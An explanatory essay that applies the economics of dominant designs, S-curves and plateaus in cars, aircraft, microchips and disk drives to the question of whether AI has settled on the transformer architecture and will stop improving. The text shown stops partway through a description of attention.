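# Will AI settle into a dominant design and plateau? How to judge the evidence, and how to plan safety work on it

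## What it would mean for AI to settle and to plateau

A dominant design is the product architecture that most producers in an industry adopt and that later improvements build on. Cars are the textbook case. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) describes how early car makers tried steam, electric and gasoline engines, used tillers or wheels for steering, and built bodies of wood or metal. Once most of them had settled on gasoline engines, steering wheels and metal bodies, their engineers turned to improving lamps, seats, pistons and fuel inlets. Many other industries followed a similar pattern, and in some of them performance eventually stopped rising much.

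Artificial intelligence may be on the same path. Most leading language models share one basic architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017, and companies release better versions every few months. Progress could slow, as it did elsewhere, or it could continue for decades within the same architecture, or a new method could replace the transformer. People who test and regulate AI would have to plan differently for each outcome, so it helps to define the outcomes strictly.

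A *plateau* is a lasting fall in the rate of improvement, on a measure without a built-in maximum, while effort continues. Improvement need not stop altogether. The fall must last, so a few slow months do not count. The measure must have no maximum because scores on a test marked out of 100 flatten near 100 however good the models become. Effort must continue because, if companies cut their spending, progress may slow for reasons that have little to do with the limits of the technology.

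*Incremental improvement* means gains made within a design without changing its basic principle. Each gain is small, but the total can be very large. A *discontinuity* is a change to a different design or method that abruptly shifts the level or pace of performance. A technology can go through all of these in turn, and it can be flat on one measure while improving on another.

### From many designs to one

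The standard account of how industries settle comes from a 1975 paper and a 1978 magazine article by William Abernathy of Harvard and James Utterback of MIT. They studied products together with the processes that make them, because a change in one often forces a change in the other. In *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, Utterback restates the model as a sequence of three states, which he calls fluid, transitional and specific.

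In the fluid state the product is crude, expensive and unreliable, but it does something that a small group of buyers badly wants. Firms change the design often. They rely on skilled workers and general-purpose equipment, which is inefficient but makes design changes cheap. Nobody knows which qualities buyers will care about, which Utterback calls target uncertainty. Nor does anyone know which line of research will deliver those qualities, which he calls technical uncertainty. Together, the two uncertainties lower the expected return on any single research project.

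The transitional state begins as buyers and producers gain experience. Target uncertainty falls, so firms can take bigger technical risks and spend more on research. At least one design becomes stable enough to sell in volume, and firms rebuild their production around it. Utterback thinks the benefits of research probably peak sometime during this period.

The specific state begins when a dominant design arrives. A few large firms now compete mainly on price, and effort moves from the product to the process of making it. Change slows because firms have already made the obvious improvements, so the likely gain from another change is small. They have also fitted product and machinery so tightly together that altering one part means altering several others, which makes changes expensive. Utterback adds that improvements in performance remain worthwhile where customers can easily judge and compare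 them. Buyers of AI models have many published test results to compare, so change may slow less for this reason in AI than it did in refrigerators.

Progress continues in the specific state. Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), which reprints parts of the 1978 article, includes the two men's estimate that minor improvements account for more than half of the total economic gain in established products such as light bulbs, paper and steel, because there are so many of them.

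The 1978 model also needs some adapting to fit AI. In a refrigerator factory, a better process mostly makes refrigerators cheaper. An AI company's process is training, and a cheaper way to train can lead directly to a better product, because the company can spend the saving on a larger training run. So a shift of effort from product to process would be weak evidence of a slowdown in AI, even though the 1978 model associates that shift with slower gains in product performance.

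### The cycle repeats

Abernathy and Utterback expected a dominant design to emerge once in the life of a product class. In 1990 Anderson and Tushman proposed that the sequence repeats. A technological breakthrough, which they call a discontinuity, opens an "era of ferment" in which new designs compete with the old technology and with each other. One design becomes dominant, and a long period of incremental change follows until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. They tested this on the histories of cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982), and found that a single standard generally followed each discontinuity where patents were not a significant factor.

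*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* found that the dominant design was always a later version of the breakthrough product, never the original. The winning design also lagged behind the industry's technical frontier at the time. An AI model's lead on every test may therefore be weak evidence that the rest of the industry will copy its design. The length of the ferment also varied, depending on what the breakthrough did to firms' existing skills. The paper predicted that ferment lasts longer when a breakthrough makes those skills obsolete than when it builds on them.

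Anderson and Tushman also found that eras of ferment accounted for most of the technical progress in the three industries. This can be true alongside Abernathy and Utterback's 1978 estimate that small improvements bring more than half of the gain, because that estimate was of economic gain, which includes every small saving multiplied over enormous volumes, while Anderson and Tushman measured advances in technical performance. The difference matters for AI. If models stopped getting more capable tomorrow but steadily got cheaper, an economist might see no slowdown for years, while a safety researcher worried about dangerous new abilities would see a plateau at once.

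Definitions of a dominant design also differ. Abernathy required the design to spread almost completely through its industry. Anderson and Tushman required a single configuration, or a narrow range of them, to take more than 50% of new sales and hold that share for at least four years, and they held that a dominant design can be recognized only in retrospect. Utterback cites George White, who argued that certain signs reveal one early, such as lifting a basic technical constraint without adding a new one, or raising the value of possible innovations in other parts of the product. These signs are suggestive, but losing designs can show them too. A design is much less likely to pass the four-year test by accident, but the test can't identify a dominant design until at least four years after it passes 50% of new sales.

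### The S-curve

Neither model gives the shape of the slowdown. People usually describe it with the S-curve, which the consultant Richard Foster popularized in a 1986 book. Performance rises slowly at first, then fast, then flattens towards a ceiling. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) summarizes his explanation. Early on, researchers spend most of their effort on learning, false starts and dead ends, so performance hardly improves. Then they apply what they have learned, and each unit of effort yields more. Eventually they exhaust the design's potential or run into physical limits, and returns shrink.

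The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

y = L / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here y is performance and t is the position along the horizontal axis. L is the ceiling, which y approaches without ever reaching. The number r sets how steeply the curve climbs. And t0 is the midpoint, where y equals exactly half of L. It is also the inflection point, the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. (Gans and colleagues use "inflection point" more loosely, for the moment when the gains become sharp. The two moments can be far apart, so it pays to check which one a writer means.)

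Suppose the curve has a ceiling of 100, a midpoint at year 5 and r = 0.69, so that the ratio of performance achieved to performance still available doubles every year. Rounded, performance in years 0 to 8 is then 3, 6, 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89. The yearly gain grows until the midpoint and shrinks after it. Percentage growth falls from the start, from about 94% in the first year to 89% in the second and 80% in the third. At any moment the growth rate is r(1 − y/L), which falls linearly as the share of the ceiling already reached, y/L, rises. Before the midpoint, progress is therefore slowing in percentage terms while speeding up in absolute terms.

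The example also shows why the ceiling is hard to estimate while the quantity is still far below it. A quantity that started at the same value and doubled every year would go 3, 6, 12, 24. The two series are nearly the same for the first two years, and a little measurement noise would hide the difference. While y is small compared with L, the logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential, so the data contain very little information about L.

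Foster plotted performance against effort, but most charts of AI progress plot it against time. Suppose performance rises by one point for every tenfold increase in effort, and companies increase their effort tenfold every two years. Plotted against time, performance rises in a straight line at half a point a year, but plotted against effort it shows steeply diminishing returns, because each point takes ten times as much effort as the one before. If companies then stop increasing their effort, the line on the time chart bends at once, even though the technology responds to effort exactly as it did before. This is why the definition of a plateau includes the words "while effort continues", and why we need data on inputs as well as results to judge whether AI has reached one.

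Gans and colleagues object to treating the curve as a fact of nature, because its shape depends on when people choose to stop exploring and start exploiting. Their example is Better Place and Tesla, two electric car companies that bet on the same lithium-ion batteries at about the same time. Better Place committed early to the batteries as they were and built stations to swap them, while Tesla kept developing the batteries and sold expensive cars to people who did not mind the price. Better Place went into liquidation in 2013, and Tesla benefited from later improvements in the batteries. Gans and colleagues conclude that strategy constrains long-run performance more than physical limits do. That seems too strong as a general rule, since no strategy would have kept a tungsten filament solid above its melting point. But it is a fair warning that a curve may flatten only because everyone has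 moved their money elsewhere.

A technology can also start improving again after a long flat stretch. Sood and Tellis, who study how new technologies overtake old ones, give the example of gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost two decades, gas discharge made a large advance and took the lead back. An observer in the fifteenth year could reasonably have concluded that it had reached its limit. More generally, Sood and Tellis describe improvement as sporadic, with spurts after long periods of no progress. If that is typical, the formula's smooth S-curve is an idealization, and any claim of a plateau should be provisional.

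### Settled at which level?

Whether an industry has settled depends on the level of detail one considers. Abernathy dated the dominance of the internal combustion engine to 1902 and that of the V-8, one particular arrangement of its cylinders, to the 1930s. By his dates, the car industry in 1915 had settled on internal combustion but not yet on how to arrange the cylinders.

Murmann and Frenken built their framework to deal with this. They treat a product as a nested hierarchy of systems, subsystems and basic components. An airplane contains wings, the wings contain flaps, and the flaps contain a skin and rivets. Every level can go through its own cycle of ferment, selection and incremental change. The top of the hierarchy is the operational principle, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for the way the parts work together to do the job. An airplane gets its lift from fixed wings and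 its thrust from a separate engine, while a helicopter gets both from one rotor. Murmann and Frenken put them in different product classes because they do the same job by different principles.

Within a class, they separate core components from peripheral ones by counting how many of the product's qualities each component affects. In their simplest example, a car has two qualities, speed and safety. The engine affects speed, the steering affects safety, and the tires affect both, so the tires are the core component. Changing a core component is risky because improving one quality can easily make another worse. Engineers usually have to adjust many other parts before the whole product works better than it did. That is why core components, once chosen, tend to stay the same for a long time, and why replacing one starts a new cycle.

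Fixing the core also makes the remaining search far easier, which is part of the benefit of a dominant design, because engineers can ignore almost all the alternatives. Murmann and Frenken use a reconstruction of the choices open to glider builders around 1900, including the number of wings and their placement, angle and span. Nine such choices allow 12,960,000 possible gliders, and fixing four of the nine choices leaves 6,000.

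On their definition, a dominant design exists when most designs in a class share the same core components, and they regard this as a matter of degree. A design can therefore be settled at a high level and still unsettled at lower levels. After IBM's System/360 set the architecture of mainframe computers, fewer firms began building whole machines, but the number of publicly traded firms making subsystems rose from 95 in 1970 to 244 in 1980. An invention can also be radical at its own level and look incremental from above, as when a completely new kind of fuel inlet transforms the work of the people who make fuel inlets but gives the driver only a slightly better car.

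The claim that "AI has settled on a design" is incomplete unless the speaker says which level of design they mean. It could be the use of neural networks, the transformer architecture, the components inside the transformer, the sequence of training stages, or the software that companies build around a finished model. The field could converge on one of these without converging on the others.

### A settled design and a plateau are separate claims

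Settling and slowing are separate events, though the models above make them easy to treat as one. All four combinations (both, either one alone, or neither) occur or come close to occurring.

| | Performance still improving | Performance flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Design settled** | Airliners after the DC-3, by operating cost | Incandescent light bulbs, by light per watt |
| **Design open** | Minicomputers in their eras of ferment, by technical performance | Flying machines in the nineteenth century, by sustained controlled flight |

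The airliner case comes from the 1978 article. Douglas introduced the DC-3 in 1936, and commercial aircraft had no other major design change until the jets of the 1950s. Manufacturers stretched and refined the same concept, and the airlines' operating cost per passenger-mile fell by another 50%. Airliners kept improving for about fifteen years after their design settled, so the settled design was not a sign that a plateau was near.

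Light bulbs are an example of what pessimists about AI have in mind, a dominant design followed by a plateau. Manufacturers settled on a coiled tungsten filament in a gas-filled bulb before the Second World War, and the light from each watt barely rose afterwards, because a hotter filament gives more light but fails sooner. Utterback notes that the bulbs still became cheaper to make, so even in this example efficiency plateaued but cost did not.

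Minicomputers are in the lower left cell because of Anderson and Tushman's finding, though they reported the share of progress made during ferment for cement, glass and minicomputers together. Even so, an industry with many rival designs can be advancing faster than it ever will again. AI designs might therefore converge only after the steepest gains, and continued variety would not mean the field was immature or weak.

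The lower right cell is the hardest to find examples for. Inventors knew the fixed-wing principle from 1809, and by the end of the century they had tried machines with 1 to 80 wings, but nobody made a sustained, controlled, powered flight with a pilot until 1903. Early aviation is an imperfect example, since few people worked on the problem and gliders did improve in the 1890s. Good examples may be rare because investors seldom keep funding a field that has neither a dominant design nor progress.

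Most of the argument about AI concerns the upper row of the table. Evidence that developers have converged on transformers would place AI in that row but would not show which column it belongs in. Deciding whether AI is more like the DC-3 or the light bulb would require separate evidence on performance and effort.

### The AI terms

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Most leading language models use the *transformer*, a neural-network architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Software first cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the more relevant ones.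 At the end, the network gives a probability for every token that could come next.

Developers train such a network in stages. In *pretraining*, they show it vast amounts of text and, after each batch, adjust the parameters slightly so that it would have given a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Predicting varied text accurately requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, and the finished network has learned much of all three. *Reinforcement learning*, or RL, comes later. The model attempts tasks, some procedure scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the parameters to make successful answers or actions more likely. The scores can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right.

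A *reasoning model* is a model trained with RL to work through a problem at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, tries approaches and often abandons them. An *agent* is a model that uses tools in a loop. It issues a command, receives the result, and issues the next command until it finishes the task or runs out of time. The same model can serve as a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

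These terms sit at different levels of Murmann and Frenken's hierarchy. The transformer is an architecture, RL is a training method that developers apply to it, and an agent is a larger system with a model inside. The first widely available reasoning model, released by OpenAI in September 2024, kept the transformer and changed the training, so someone tracking only the architecture would have recorded no change. Under Anderson and Tushman's four-year rule, nobody could call reasoning models a dominant design before September 2028, even if they had taken more than half of new sales on the day of that release.

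*Compute* is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train or run a model. Reasoning models and agents use far more compute when they run than a chatbot that answers at once. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same performance because methods have improved. If a new training method gives the same result with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

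Compute belongs on the horizontal axis of Foster's chart because it is the largest part of effort that can be counted. A gain in algorithmic efficiency shifts the whole curve to the left, so each level of performance takes less compute. A chart of AI performance against time combines compute, algorithmic efficiency, and the labor of the researchers who find better methods, so a bend in it could come from any of the three.

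## What happened in cars, aircraft, microchips and other industries

Industries that settled long ago provide base rates, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases. For AI, we would like to know how often an industry converges on one design, how long the design lasts, whether progress then stops, and whether anyone predicted the stop. Cars, aircraft and microchips have long records, and a few statistical studies cover other products such as cement kilns and disk drives.

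### Cars

Between 1905 and 1909 Ford developed five engine designs, with two to six cylinders, and tested them by selling them to customers. Craftsmen built the engines with general-purpose tools. Utterback counts the Model T, which came out of this experience, as a dominant design from 1909. Within fifteen years Ford was making 2 million engines of that design a year, and it changed the product only in small steps.

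The number of American car makers still kept growing until it peaked at 75 in 1923, the year Dodge brought out a car with a closed body made entirely of steel. Such cars made up half of American production by 1925 and 80% by 1926. In the two years after the peak, 23 firms left the industry or merged. By 1930, 35 had gone, and another 20 left during the Depression. Utterback links the collapse to the steel body. A likely reason is cost, since stamping steel panels takes huge presses and a set of dies for each shape, which are too expensive for a firm that sells a few thousand cars a year.

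Utterback's chapter therefore contains two candidates for the dominant design, fourteen years apart. A theory is hard to refute if the historian can pick whichever candidate best fits the fall in the number of firms. *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma* (2015) argues instead that exits often rise long before any dominant design emerges, because one product turns out to be far more popular than anyone expected. Each competitor must then decide whether to follow it, based on how its cost of adjusting compares with the others'. The study tests this explanation on the early car industry, with the Model T as the unexpected hit. Exits can rise while the number of firms is still growing, as long as enough new ones enter, so the 1923 peak does not rule this explanation out.

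A fall in the number of firms is, by itself, weak evidence that a design has settled. If the rival explanation is right, a wave of exits may only mean that some firm has a very successful product. Murmann and Frenken also leave open whether a dominant design causes the changes in an industry's structure or results from them, and they point out that computers and telecommunications do not show the usual rise and fall in the number of firms.

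Major inventions in cars became rarer. Richard Fabris studied 32 of them in a 1966 dissertation that Utterback draws on, and 70% came before 1935. Cars kept improving, in ways that depended on what makers chose to pursue. The economist Christopher Knittel estimated in *Automobiles on Steroids* (2011) that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006 if new American cars had kept their 1980 weight and power. It rose by about 15%, because makers put most of the engineering gains into heavier and more powerful cars. Fuel economy alone would have made the industry look close to its limit.

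### Aircraft

Utterback, following the economist Almarin Phillips, describes the DC-3 as the most economical large, fast plane able to fly long distances. It was not the largest, fastest or longest-range airliner of its day. Later piston airliners improved on it for about two decades, and then jets abruptly raised the speed of air travel. The DC-3 cruised at roughly 200 miles an hour, and the last big piston airliners at somewhat over 300. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at well over 500.

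Airliner speed has hardly changed since the Boeing 707. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, is no faster. Drag and fuel consumption rise steeply as an aircraft nears the speed of sound. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and only British Airways and Air France bought it. So airliner speed levelled off well short of what was physically possible, at the point where passengers would no longer pay for more.

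Jet airliners of 2019 look much like those of 1970 and fly at the same speed, but they cost far less to run. In *Fuel Burn of New Commercial Jet Aircraft*, a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, Zheng and Rutherford (2020) found that new jets in 2019 burned 41% less fuel than those of 1970 to carry a given load a given distance, a fall of about 1% a year.

The world airspeed record shows a different kind of stop. It rose from 469 miles an hour in 1939 to 1,132 in 1956 and 2,070 in 1965, or almost 6% a year over 26 years. Extending that trend to 2026 gives over 60,000 miles an hour, more than twice the speed needed to leave the Earth. The US Air Force set the last record, 2,193 miles an hour, with the SR-71 spy plane in July 1976.

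Physics was part of the reason, because at such speeds air heats a plane's skin until ordinary aluminum weakens. But faster flight was possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had already reached 4,520 miles an hour in 1967. Satellites were taking over much of the spying, missiles could fly faster than piloted aircraft, and a faster jet would have been very expensive, so governments largely stopped trying. The record is therefore not a plateau in the strict sense, although it looks like one on a chart.

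### Microchips

Into the 1980s the fastest computers used bipolar transistors, tiny switches that in the quickest circuits draw current all the time. The rival design, CMOS, pairs two kinds of transistor so that almost no current flows except during switching. CMOS was slower, but it ran cooler, so makers could fit far more transistors on a chip. IBM moved its mainframes to CMOS in 1994. The first of these machines were slower than the bipolar ones they replaced, so a comparison of top speeds that year would have favored the design that was about to disappear. CMOS overtook bipolar only towards the end of the decade.

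Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 why smaller transistors could run faster without making the chip hotter. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C V² f

Here C is its capacitance (how much charge each volt requires), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by a factor of 1.4, V² falls by a factor of about 2, and f can rise by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then uses half as much power and takes up half the area, so each square millimeter gives off as much heat as before, while the chip runs 1.4 times as fast.

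By the mid-2000s designers could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors would leak too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged and halves its area, so the heat from each square millimeter doubles. Intel's Pentium chips had gone from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3,800 in 2004, a 38-fold rise. The company had expected that line of designs to reach 10,000 megahertz, but it cancelled a 4,000-megahertz version in 2004. In 2023 its fastest desktop chip peaked at 6,000 megahertz.

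Transistor counts kept climbing. A Pentium 4 from 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip for AI work, has 80 billion. That is 640 times as many, or a doubling about every two years. Part of the rise came from bigger chips, since the H100 has about seven times the area. The number per square millimeter doubled roughly every 2.8 years. The two chips do different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that growth in density also slowed, though far less than growth in clock speed. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put many processors side by side, which helps only with work that a program can split into parts, such as training neural networks.

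Keeping transistor counts growing at the same pace took more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its starting value, or by 6.8% a year. This may exaggerate the decline, because some of the spending went on other goals, such as lower power use. They also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole.

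One can work out roughly what would have happened if the chip companies had stopped adding researchers. Assume that research gets harder as the transistor count rises, at the pace that Bloom and colleagues measured. With a constant number of researchers, growth after t years would then be

g = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068 t)

With steady research effort, growth would have slowed gradually, without an abrupt stop, from 35% a year to about 17% after fifteen years. The doubling time would have stretched from two years to about four. By this estimate, Moore's law, the rule of thumb that transistor counts double every two years, depended on companies continually adding researchers.

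### Calling the ceiling in advance

Chip makers print circuits with light, in a process called photolithography, and experts have repeatedly expected light to reach its limit and be replaced by X-rays or electron beams. Optical printing machines lasted much longer than forecast, partly because their components and the technologies around them improved in ways that nobody had predicted. In their survey of the literature, Murmann and Frenken list Rebecca Henderson's 1995 paper on these machines as a study of the failure of the life-cycle idea as a forecasting tool.

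The formula behind such forecasts shows how they went wrong. The smallest feature that a machine can print is about

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k depends on the rest of the process. Take light of 193 nanometers. A forecaster who assumed k = 0.8 and NA = 0.6, reasonable values at one time, would have put the limit at 257 nanometers. Engineers eventually got k below 0.3, and they raised NA to 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the silicon. With k = 0.28 that gives 40 nanometers. The formula was correct throughout. The mistake was to treat two of its terms as constants when other people were working hard to change them.

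Clayton Christensen of Harvard found something similar in disk drives. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), he tracked drive components, such as the heads that read and write data, company by company. Progress in individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. Some manufacturers decided that a component was near its limit and moved to a new one, while others got far more out of the old one. The firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage over those that waited. He also suggested that expecting a technology to stall may cause it to stall, because the company stops investing in it.

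The same could happen to pretraining if the leading companies came to believe that it had reached its limit. To check whether it really had, or whether companies had just stopped trying to improve it, a researcher would have to do what Christensen did and find a firm that kept trying.

Forecasts for disk drives have a mixed record. In an undated Network Computing article, *Storage Density & Kryder's Law*, an expert named Zhu expected conventional drives to hit "an absolute limit to growth within the next two to three years", but said people were already thinking about other ways to store the data. Density has since risen, partly because manufacturers changed how they record.

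One such change was to magnetize the disk at right angles to its surface instead of along it. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* describes how a research team worked out that this could raise density to almost ten times the level at which heat starts to erase data recorded the older way. When the piece was written, drives using the new method were shipping at about 300 gigabits per square inch, and it put the method's limit near 1,000 in demonstrations and lower in products. The forecast was roughly right. Gains slowed in the 2010s, and products ended up near 1,000. In the mid-2020s Seagate began selling large numbers of drives that heat the disk with a laser while writing, one of the successors the piece had named.

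The accuracy of the forecasts seems to have depended on how much they covered. Physicists could closely estimate the limit of one recording method from a known cause, the loss of data to heat. Forecasts for a whole product class did badly because they also depended on nobody finding another method. Nobody has a theory of language models as precise as the theory of magnetic grains, so forecasts of an AI ceiling have a weaker basis even for a single method.

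### Testing the pattern on many technologies

Case histories can easily be chosen to fit a pattern, so it matters whether the pattern survives when researchers set their definitions in advance and count. Anderson and Tushman's study of cement, glass and minicomputers is the best-known attempt. They tracked one measure of performance over each industry's whole history, using production capacity for cement kilns and glass machines and processor speed for minicomputers. A breakthrough was a sharp jump in that measure, and a dominant design had to pass the 50% test described earlier. Sales always peaked after the dominant design had emerged, so rising sales don't show that an industry has settled on a design.

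Output per kiln reflects little about fuel use, quality or labor, so the study could miss the gains one would expect after a design settles. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* also predicts that eras of ferment get shorter when several breakthroughs in a row build on the same skills. On that view, AI would settle faster after each breakthrough if its breakthroughs kept reusing what its engineers already know.

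Sood and Tellis tested whether technologies follow an S-curve in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They complained that earlier work relied on scattered evidence and on circular definitions, which called an innovation radical because of its eventual effect. They defined each technology by its scientific principle, so magnetic and optical storage count as two technologies. They collected yearly performance figures for 14 technologies in the markets for computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Performance typically improved in irregular steps separated by long flat stretches, rather than along a single S-curve. New technologies also did not reliably follow the textbook pattern of starting out worse than the old ones and overtaking them once.

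Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which treats progress as a series of jumps with waits between them. They compared its forecasts with those of eight other models, including Moore's law and Kryder's law, a similar rule for disk drives. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional models, and neither law held across markets.

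A simplified example shows why this matters for spotting a plateau. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of improving in any given year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of three flat years in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so three flat years would be very weak evidence that the technology had reached its limit. Ten flat years would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. For a technology that had improved every year, even two flat years would be surprising. How long an observer must wait before inferring a plateau therefore depends on how irregular past progress has been, which is hard to judge for AI because its record is short.

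These studies do not agree on a single law. In a later review, *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions*, Borgianni and Rotini (2012) found that some researchers openly question whether the S-curve and the dominant-design model hold in general, while many others think they hold only under certain conditions. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The S-curve describes some components of some products well, but it is a poor default for predicting when a particular technology will slow.

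### How often, how long, and what came next

Dominant designs are common, as Anderson and Tushman found in three industries, though probably less common than the literature suggests. Murmann and Frenken summarize a 1999 study by Frenken, Saviotti and Trommetter of four products, which had more mixed results. Helicopters converged on two turboshaft engines and a single rotor, and microcomputers converged on Microsoft's operating systems. Aircraft converged only from 1933 to 1942 and motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949. Variety in both then grew again as people found more uses for them.

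The study found lasting convergence in two of four cases. That is a small sample, but the study could have found failures, whereas many others start with an industry famous for its dominant design and so are certain to find a success. It is reasonable to expect most new industries to converge, and some of that convergence not to last.

Utterback treats the DC-3 as the dominant design from 1936 until the jets of the 1950s, which conflicts with the 1999 study's findings on aircraft. The two accounts probably differ because they cover different classes of aircraft. Airliners stayed alike for two decades, while aircraft of all kinds became more varied. The same could happen in AI, with chatbots becoming more alike while models for robots or biology develop in different directions.

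The lifetimes of dominant designs vary too much to give a useful average. Internal combustion lasted more than a century before electric cars, counting plug-in hybrids, passed a fifth of new car sales worldwide in 2024. Disk drives recorded data along the disk's surface for about fifty years. The motorcycle design lasted twelve years and the aircraft design nine. The transformer is about as old as the shortest-lived of these designs, and we can't tell from these cases whether it has one year left or eighty.

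What happened to performance afterwards is more regular. In four well-known cases one measure levelled off while another kept improving for decades:

| Product | Settled design | Measure that levelled off | Measure that kept improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Subsonic jet | Cruising speed, from about 1960 | Fuel per load carried |
| Processors | CMOS | Clock speed, from about 2004 | Transistors per chip |
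| Light bulbs | Tungsten filament | Light per watt | Price and labor per bulb |
| American cars | Gasoline engine, closed steel body | Miles per gallon, for much of 1980–2006 | Engine power |

The light bulb row uses Utterback's figures. Between 1909 and 1955, the price of a 60-watt bulb fell from $1.60 to $0.20, even before adjusting for inflation, and the labor per bulb fell from 3 minutes to 0.18. Light output also rose, mostly in the earlier years.

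Historians favor products that succeeded, so the table leans towards technologies that kept improving on some measure. Even so, it is hard to find an important product that stopped improving on every measure while companies were still spending heavily on it. Normally, progress seems to shift from one kind of improvement to another. That shift can still matter a great deal to users. For example, fifty years of better fuel economy in airliners did not get passengers across the Atlantic any faster.

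Major inventions also tend to come before most of an industry's sales. In semiconductors, eight of the thirteen major product innovations between 1950 and 1968 came in the first seven years, when the industry made less than 5% of the period's total sales. Sales took off as major inventions slowed. Utterback takes these figures from a 1971 study by John Tilton. Booming sales of AI products are therefore poor evidence of whether fundamental advances are continuing.

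### Recognizing a dominant design in time

One objection to all these base rates is that the people who collected them already knew the outcomes. Anderson and Tushman thought hindsight was unavoidable, and video recorders show why. An engineer who compared Sony's and JVC's machines in the early 1970s would probably have expected Sony to win, since JVC entered late and lagged technically until the mid-1970s. But JVC's VHS format beat Sony's Betamax. *Dominant Designs and The Survival of Firms* attributes the victory mainly to strategy. JVC built alliances with other manufacturers in Japan, then in Europe and the United States, while Sony relied on its reputation and deliberately avoided supplying machines for others to sell.

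In *Dominant designs and the survival of firms* (1995), Fernando Suárez and Utterback studied whether a dominant design affects which firms survive. Their method partly answers the objection. For each of six industries, they gave an expert a rough idea of their theory without showing the expert their data on firms. The expert then named the dominant design and when it was introduced, and Suárez and Utterback checked the date against published sources. They found that the emergence of a dominant design had a strong and statistically significant effect on survival.

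Their procedure stopped them from choosing whichever design best fitted the exits, which was the weakness in the story about cars. But hindsight could still have influenced the experts, because they knew which design had won. They also dated each design from its introduction, when nobody could have known that it would win. In 1923 the closed steel body was one new model from one manufacturer. The study also can't be used to estimate how often an industry fails to produce a dominant design, because the question assumed that each industry had one.

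A better reply would be to predict dominance before it happens and then check. *Dominant Design Prediction with Phylogenetic Networks* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2024) attempts this with data on Chinese mobile phones. It treats each phone as a bundle of technologies and calls a technology dominant once more than half of a year's new phones contain it. On average this took about three years from the technology's first appearance. The paper links each year's phones to the next year's in a kind of family tree, then trains a neural network on the tree to spot future dominant technologies in the year they first appear, by picking out the phones that contain them.

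The approach shows that early prediction can at least be tested, but predicting which phone features will win is easier than predicting whether AI will settle into a dominant design. Phone features are mostly small parts that a maker can add without redesigning the rest, so they may spread much faster than a new architecture would. He and colleagues also drop Anderson and Tushman's requirement that a design hold its share for four years, which is the part of the test that nobody can apply in real time. Their network learned from thousands of phones in one market, with many past winners. Language models have had only one winning architecture, so there is almost nothing to train a predictor on.

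An observer of AI can still apply the parts of the test that do not need hindsight, by counting the share of new models that use a given design and checking whether that share is rising or falling from year to year. The record of lifetimes above gives no reason to be very confident in a forecast that the design will keep its share in later years.

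## Checking whether AI's design has settled

Observers can measure the share of new models that use a given design at each level of the hierarchy, from the basic principle to the finished product.

The most useful public record is Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which collects diagrams and fact sheets on the internal design of language models. Its 2026 entries, up to 23 November, cover 93 models from roughly forty developers. Raschka explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that he adds models as technical reports and configuration files appear, so nearly all of them are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the architecture of their leading models. Anderson and Tushman's test uses a design's share of sales, so nobody outside those companies can apply it strictly. Outsiders can only measure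 a design's share of new models with published designs.

### The principle and the core component

Every model in the gallery works on the same principle. It predicts one token, adds it to the text and predicts the next. Before 2017, engineers already used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, in this way, so the transformer changed the core component but kept the principle. Around 2020, after OpenAI's GPT-3, most labs began building one general text predictor instead of a separate system for each language task. Counting from then, the principle passed the four-year test in 2024.

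Attention is the core component in Murmann and Frenken's sense, since it affects how accurate a model is, how fast it runs, how much memory it needs and how long a text it can handle. For each token the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). The output for token t is a weighted sum of the values so far:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ

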